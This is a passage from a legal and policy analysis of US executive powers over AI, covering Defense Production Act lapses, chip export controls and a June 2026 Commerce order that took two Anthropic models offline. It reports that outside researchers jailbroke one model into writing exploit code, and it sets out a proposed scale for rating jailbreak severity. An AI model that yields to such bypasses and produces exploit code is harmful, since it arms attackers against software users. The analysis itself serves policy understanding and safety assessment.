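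### A power with an expiry date

The DPA has always had a sunset clause, which ends most of its powers, including those in Title I, on a set date unless Congress renews them. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It has also let the powers lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in autumn 2025.

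The powers expired on 30 September 2025 and were not restored until 12 November, when Trump signed a temporary funding law. In the meantime, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones. As Ramish and colleagues explain, companies still had to carry out the rated contracts they already held, and they kept their protection from damages claims. A lapse would, however, have blocked a threat like Hegseth's, because it depended on a new order.

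Congress has since renewed the Act for months at a time. The November law extended it to 30 January 2026, and the annual defence act passed in December 2025 extended it to 30 September 2026. A further temporary funding act (Congressional Record, 2026) extended it to 11 December 2026. That act passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and became law on 2 September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. Title I therefore did not lapse at the end of September, but in early December it was again days from expiring.

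The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would renew the powers until 30 September 2031 but limit Title I to addressing national emergencies declared by the president, natural disasters declared under federal disaster law, and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 on 15 April 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth's ultimatum. In June Representative Davidson of Ohio proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill. By 13 August no senator had introduced a matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service.

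The new condition would have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out, because a disagreement over contract terms is not in itself an emergency. But a president could declare one, or try to rely on an old one, as Biden did with the 2015 emergency over cyber activity. The condition might even encourage presidents to keep an emergency in force permanently, since agencies issue about 350,000 rated contracts and orders a year and would need a declaration to keep issuing them. It also would not settle whether Title I lets the government rewrite a supplier's terms or only buy on the terms the supplier already offers, which was the question that divided the Pentagon and Anthropic.

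## Export controls on chips and model weights

Unlike the DPA, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) has no expiry date. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has used it to decide which AI chips companies may sell to China, and has reversed itself several times. No other executive power over AI has such a long record of use.

### Why Commerce can act quickly

ECRA gives the Commerce Department broad power to list controlled items, require licences, prohibit unlicensed exports and take almost any other step needed to carry out the Act. Congress also removed most of the procedure that slows other agencies. *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, exempts Commerce from the notice-and-comment process and from the waiting period before a rule takes effect. It also removes the usual route by which companies ask a court to review an agency's action. A company can still argue that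 the department violated the Constitution or acted outside ECRA altogether, but such claims are harder to win.

Instead of those steps, the president must notify one committee in each chamber of Congress before changing the export regulations, and explain the proposed changes. The section gives the committees no veto. A letter to one company does not change the regulations, so the section's wording does not seem to require notice of it.

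The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often invites public comments anyway, but it does so through interim final rules, which it issues in final form before considering the comments. Its October 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November, a month before the deadline for comments.

### Control by listing and control by letter

BIS usually controls a product by adding an entry to the Commerce Control List. Each entry describes a kind of item by its technical features, and the regulations set out which destinations require an export licence. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000.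 The controls also cover chips made in Taiwan with American technology, including Nvidia's. Other controls depend on the buyer or the intended use.

BIS can also control an export by sending one company an is-informed letter. According to its *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), each letter specifies the items or activities that now need a licence, how BIS will judge applications and how to apply. A company that ignores the letter faces the same civil or criminal penalties as for breaking a published rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the power as covering activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. BIS says it also covers military uses and any other activity contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, which would exclude very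 little. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule, and in June 2026 it apparently applied the same power to two AI models already in public use.

A company that needs a licence goes through these steps:

1. It works out which list entry covers its product, and whether the destination, the buyer or the intended use triggers a licence requirement or qualifies for an exception.
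2. It applies to BIS, describing the item, the quantity, the buyer and the use.
3. BIS and other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy, review the application. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant will almost certainly fail, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open.
4. BIS refuses the licence or grants it, often with conditions.

ECRA's section on licensing sets a goal of about 30 days for this process, but the goal does not bind the department.

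If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law also treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A chip designer in California may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer on a work visa can see certain designs. The rule matters to AI companies because up to 70% of the technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), an article critical of the controls. That figure overstates how many people the rule affects because it includes naturalised citizens and permanent residents, whom the law does not count as foreign persons.

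BIS has long held that letting a foreigner run software remotely on an American server is not an export, provided the user cannot download the software or obtain its code, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that view, sending model weights abroad could be an export, but using the model to answer a foreign customer's questions would not be.

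### Redesigned chips, 2022 to 2024

On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. Nvidia disclosed the requirement to its investors. Its competitor AMD received a similar notice. Six weeks later, on 7 October, BIS issued a public rule that applied to all sellers and also covered equipment for making advanced chips.

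The October 2022 rule restricted chips that combined high processing power with very fast connections to other chips. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower connections, and it later made a similar version of the H100. Both were legal to sell until BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing the connection-speed test with limits based on processing power and processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then produced the H20, which has much less processing power but plenty of fast memory, so it still runs trained models well.

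These episodes qualify premise 3, that the executive can bind companies sooner than a legislature can. BIS bound Nvidia immediately in August 2022 and the whole industry within a few weeks. But engineers can see from a published threshold exactly what they may build, and BIS took a year to respond to the first redesign. It spent most of that year deciding what to do, which exemptions from procedure cannot shorten.

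### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended chip licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies would have faced few limits, most other countries would have faced caps on the computing power they could buy, and arms-embargoed countries such as China would have remained largely cut off.

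The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time, as entry 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the proposed reporting rule, but exempted published weights. BIS had a good reason to add it, because a foreign government that obtains a finished model's weights can skip the training that the chip controls are meant to prevent. But because published weights were exempt, the entry could protect only the lead that closed models have over open ones, which AISI estimated at four to seven months in hacking.

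Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Kirkland & Ellis, *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework*, 2025). Its press release promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but neither came for 18 months.

In the meantime, exporters had to work out which older requirements still applied. One, from November 2023, required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies even when they operated outside China. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the surrounding provisions, so it was unclear whether the promise not to enforce them also covered this requirement. BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that the requirement remained in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*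 (2026). By then, more than a year had passed since the administration abandoned the rule in a press release.

### Reversals on the H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it also needed a licence for the H20, even though the chip complied with the published limits. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and commitments. Three months later the administration assured the company that it could resume sales (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip.

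BIS put the new policy into its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, the day it was published. For exports from the United States to China and Macau, the rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips. Shipments of a product, such as the H200, to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

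BIS had also learned from the redesigns, so it limited the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Nvidia therefore cannot design a new chip to fall just under the 21,000 threshold.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had requested in those applications. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Defense Department has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. These figures come from a House Foreign Affairs Committee report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Some approved sales may not have been completed, and Nvidia said it had made only limited shipments.

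Nvidia also said that review and licensing had taken more than half a year, far longer than the 30 days in ECRA. This was even though Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A rule that loosens a control can take effect in a day, but a company still has to wait for its licence.

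### The government's share of the revenue

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a comparable AMD chip to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA says that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. Several former officials pointed to the ECRA provision in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi warned that the arrangement made American security look "negotiable for the right fee" and asked what legal authority the administration had for it.

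A BIS official told the same publication that the licences did not explicitly list the payment as a condition. That might help the government argue that the payment was not a licence fee, but it does not answer Krishnamoorthi's question, because the government still needs a legal basis for taking the money.

For the H200, the administration raised the share to 25% and collected it differently. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and the exporter must bring them to the United States for a security review before sending them to China. The government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the payment is formally an import tariff rather than an export fee. The tariff is imposed under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds.

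A Lawfare article on these deals argues that the revenue-sharing conditions are illegal fees, but acknowledges that BIS may say the two-step structure avoids the ban. The January rule weakens that defence because it offers case-by-case review only for chips shipped from the United States, and keeps the presumption of denial for the same chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China. A company that wants a realistic chance of a licence therefore has to pay the tariff. The government can reply that routing the chips through the United States allows American laboratories to test them, which is a genuine security purpose. But testing does not explain the 25% charge, and the critics are right that, in substance, the company is paying for permission to export.

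The companies that pay have little reason to sue, since they want the licences. The Lawfare article suggests that other chip customers could sue if Chinese demand raised their prices or delayed their orders, and that some states perhaps could too.

### Controls as something to trade

The administration has also used export controls in negotiations with China. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the businesses they own, so that a listed firm could not buy through a subsidiary. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year in a notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China paused its new controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick likewise linked the return of the H20 to talks over rare earths.

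Such bargaining may be proper, since ECRA serves foreign policy as well as security, and a supply of rare earths has military value. But subsidiaries posed the same danger in November as in September. A company deciding whether to build a data centre, or an ally deciding whether to adopt matching controls, has to guess whether an American control reflects a lasting danger or a temporary negotiating position.

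Graylin and Rosenwasser think the chip controls failed even as security measures. They argue that China's AI companies came closer to the American frontier during three years of tightening, and that the restrictions pushed them to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry. They also point out that after Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it in order to support Chinese chipmakers. This is their strongest point, because it shows that the United States cannot restore Chinese dependence on its chips just by lifting a control. The narrowing gap is weaker evidence, because Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 legally for about a year and the H20 for longer, and nobody knows how they would have done under tighter controls or none.

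### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on chips located in other countries. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not an export. It kept that position when it imposed the chip controls in 2022.

BIS acted four years later, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose chips Chinese firms use remotely. It announced an interim final rule in mid-November 2026, and the rule took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about the Commerce Department's delay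 in restricting exports to Megaspeed.

The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere if the seller knows they will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. That is about 570 chips at 21,000 TPP each, the limit in the H200 rule. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers.

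The same rule finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091, the only entry written for model weights. If the government wants to use export controls to keep a particular model's weights in the country, its quickest option is now to send the developer a letter.

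## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one AI model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software against hackers. By the end of that week, the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a letter under its export control powers, and the company had switched off both versions worldwide.

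### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an is-informed letter addressed only to Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed an individual licence to export either model to any country, or to release it to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

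The requirement covered some Anthropic staff, who were neither American citizens nor permanent residents. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Both models were offline by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's other models kept running. An Associated Press report on ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced AI. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary testing of new models.

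Lutnick had not barred Americans from using the models. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 with the weakness that worried the government. Export controls divide people by citizenship and residence, which are poor predictors of who will misuse a hacking tool.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which appears in Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He said the jailbreak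 enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export control as a last resort.

Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 supports the government's concern. The company says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards. A gap in those safeguards could therefore be serious, even if the first people to find it obtained little of value.

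Anthropic accepts that Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. But Anthropic denies that this revealed any special danger. When its staff tested other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

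The company also says a bypass need not be serious. It deliberately sets its filters to refuse many harmless requests, so a minor jailbreak usually unlocks only some of those. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Anthropic also disputes what happened before the letter. It says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and never genuinely asked it to cooperate, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The Miami Herald reported that a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

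Anthropic has the better public evidence on how serious the jailbreak was. It named the models it tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, whereas the government has published no technical findings. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and its tests cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, so the tests cannot rule out that someone else could have used the same technique to get something worse.

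Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler, when pressed on who had done the analysis, pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. Yet Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate. The two judgements could both be right, since a strong safeguard can still have a gap, but they make it harder to see why the government could not wait a few days.

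Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. A judge later found the government's measures in that dispute illegal, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The government also reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. But officials put pressure on Anthropic's main competitor too. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, though Anthropic had received a legal order.

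### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, as the law firm behind Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains:

- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), part of the Commerce Department's export regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports. There must be an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in a country of concern such as China or Russia.

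Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk. But that risk does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a Canadian programmer or a British government laboratory. The firm calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

The government could reply that nobody can reliably tell a Chinese intelligence officer from a Canadian programmer online, and Anthropic's inability to check nationality supports this. It is a good security argument, but accepting it as a legal argument would turn a power over specific exports to particular countries into a power over all foreign use of any product sold online.

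### What did Anthropic export?

Both provisions apply only to exports and related transfers. The letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and releasing them to foreign nationals. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things such a control might cover: the model's weights, its outputs, and remote access to it.

Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights stayed on the servers when customers used it, so a control on weights would not have affected ordinary users and would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that this could have kept some of the researchers best able to fix the safeguards away from the model. Commerce also had no usable list entry for weights, because it had promised in May 2025 not to enforce the only one.

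The second reading treats each answer from the model as an export. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items. Some cyberattack tools are controlled, so working attack code might qualify, and the model would clearly have released it to the user. This reading comes closest to the danger that worried the government, but it does not match Lutnick's letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves, without mentioning particular outputs or saying which controlled items they might help someone build. Most answers from a general-purpose model have nothing to do with cyberattacks, so this reading could support requiring a licence for some answers but not for all use. To justify a complete ban, the government would have to show that the safeguards could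 not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which Anthropic disputes.

The third reading, that remote access is an export, is the only one that directly covers everything Lutnick restricted. It is also the weakest, because a user types a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, the design or the source code. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, not possession of a technology.

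BIS's earlier positions weaken the Commerce Department's case. The bureau has long held that remote use of software is not an export, a view based on its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied for years on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release, because the technology stays hidden from the user.

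The government's best answer is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If a competitor can copy much of a model by distilling it, selling access begins to resemble handing over the technology.

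The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source from the object code, but the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of laborious copying should not make a chatbot's answer a controlled release. Distillation also takes an enormous number of queries, so it would justify limits on bulk use more readily than a ban on a single question.

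In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would close this gap by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown takes it as a sign that BIS lacked this power. On its own, the bill is weak evidence of what ECRA meant in 2018, since only one chamber had passed it and legislators sometimes propose a law just to remove doubt. It carries more weight here because BIS had taken the same view since before ECRA existed. When BIS acted against rented chips in November 2026, its main licence requirement still applied to shipments of chips, which are exports under any reading of the law.

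Anthropic might also have used an exemption for software that is already widely available to the public, which the essay calls "a plausible out". But claiming that the public already had the software would have been in tension with the company's stronger argument, that users never received it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would not have been a safer choice. The Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia, so the Act can cover services as well as goods. But it bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The existing national emergency over communications technology concerns threats from foreign adversaries and was designed for imports. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

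Before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible". The *Harvard Law Review* essay examined the letter and called its legal basis "novel and uncertain". The essay's assessment is more reliable. Commerce had a good claim to control the weights and an arguable one to control some outputs, but only the ban on remote access forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from public use.

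### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion, an American company in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada.

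Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" on the grounds that a company that falls behind in AI during a suspension cannot regain that ground. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

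Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. A court would probably have dismissed it anyway as moot, because no live dispute remained. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (quoted in Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The withdrawal left open both that question and whether remote access to a model is an export.

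Anthropic had a more direct interest in suing than Legion did, but also good reasons not to. It was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. Its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion, and it had filed confidentially to go public. It was also meeting officials daily and could reasonably expect a negotiated release sooner than a judgment.

### How the controls ended

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed American companies and government agencies without a licence. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick said "appropriate safeguards" were in place but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

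The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place. For the next four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could legally use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence to use Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. It had been available for three days before the order and was then offline for nearly 19 days.

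The main technical change was a new filter. Anthropic worked with the government to train it, and says it blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a wide release. It promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended nearly two years of existing cooperation. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests.

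The dispute had also shown that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with
3. how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
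4. how easily someone else could find it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. In June, such a scale might have given both sides a more definite question to argue about than whether the jailbreak amounted to a cyber weapon.

### What the shutdown achieved, and what it cost

The order gave the government strong leverage. Within three weeks it had a better filter and a promise of earlier access to future models. The case for the order depends largely on whether getting them required a shutdown, and public evidence does not settle what was said in the disputed conversation before 12 June. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix the weakness, the order obtained something that a request had not. If Anthropic is right that nobody genuinely asked, the government might have got the same filter without taking the models offline.

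The order did little to keep the demonstrated capability away from attackers. If weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had Fable 5 do, attackers could use those instead, including a Chinese model beyond the reach of American export controls. The shutdown did remove the risk that someone would use the same technique, or a better one, to reach Mythos 5's more dangerous abilities, but the government has not published enough information to measure that benefit.

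Defenders lost access as well. CEPA quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who concluded that "the Fable 5 export controls harm US cybersecurity". Moussouris had seen the evidence because she reviewed Amazon's research, but Anthropic had chosen her to do so. Anthropic argued that other models can do the same routine security work as Fable 5. If so, defenders could switch to them for three weeks, and the harm to Fable 5's users was probably limited. Mythos 5's partners had a stronger complaint, since Anthropic says no other model matches it at finding and exploiting flaws.

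Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. This was an odd result for a safety order, because the institute tests advanced AI for this kind of risk. Anthropic says the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. European officials and other American allies were frustrated that they depended on decisions in Washington. The second letter prolonged the problem because it covered only American institutions. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore its international partners' access to Mythos 5.

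### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether officials had invited the company to fix the problem first. They wanted answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick sent his second letter to Anthropic.

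One of the members' questions was whether the order was legal. ECRA exempts the Commerce Department from ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, but they said section 4817 requires a separate process, with participation by other agencies and notice to the public, before the department can control a model as an emerging technology.

At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required. He explained that BIS does not "necessarily" put is-informed letters through the interagency review that licence applications receive. This is a reasonable defence of the order under section 744.22(b), but it does not address the House members' point about section 4817's requirements for emerging technologies. Because the order rested on both provisions, the government would have to show either that section 4817 requires no such process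 here or that section 744.22(b) was enough by itself.

A review might have helped even if the law did not require one. The Defense Department could have assessed the military-intelligence risk, and the State Department could have warned about cutting off Britain's testers. Waiting a few days for a review would have done little harm if the capability was already available in other models, but the delay would have been serious if Sacks was right about the danger.

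Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

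The Commerce Department could have been more open without writing a full set of rules. Just Security suggested that it publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models might face similar restrictions. Mayer Brown suggested a temporary category on the export control list, from which all developers could learn which technical features concern the government. Either would have given OpenAI or Google some idea of how to avoid the same letter. Anthropic objected to the process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent procedure.

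Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next AI company come forward, since testing under Trump's June order is voluntary. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing advanced models. For now, he added, companies know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of their models if they stay outside the voluntary process.

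## Voluntary agreements between the White House and AI companies

A president can also ask an AI company to do something voluntarily. Unlike an order, a request needs no legal power, because the company can consent. Officials don't have to publish a rule for comment, and companies seldom sue over something they agreed to. The reporting rule under the DPA never got through rulemaking, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had a doubtful legal basis. An agreement avoids both problems, but the government cannot enforce it and has to rely on what the company hopes to gain by cooperating or fears to lose by refusing.

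President Biden's White House first sought voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, before it turned to the DPA. Sixteen companies eventually signed eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, including testing models before release and protecting unreleased weights. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, but they could use only the companies' public disclosures, so a company that kept a promise in private would have looked much like one that had ignored it.

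### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Much of the order concerns the government's own cyber defences. Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate to find and patch software flaws, and told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

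Section 3 deals with new models. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
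2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before its public release. The classification depends only on hacking ability, so a model unusually helpful for making a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

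Every step is optional for the developer. Section 3 states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already hold under other laws. Lutnick could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue simply because officials had made the voluntary review compulsory in practice.

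Officials presented the detailed framework to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to it but the administration did not plan to publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers submit models for review when they are nearly ready to launch. The government holds the models in high-security environments during the review, and the developer's employees may have limited access.

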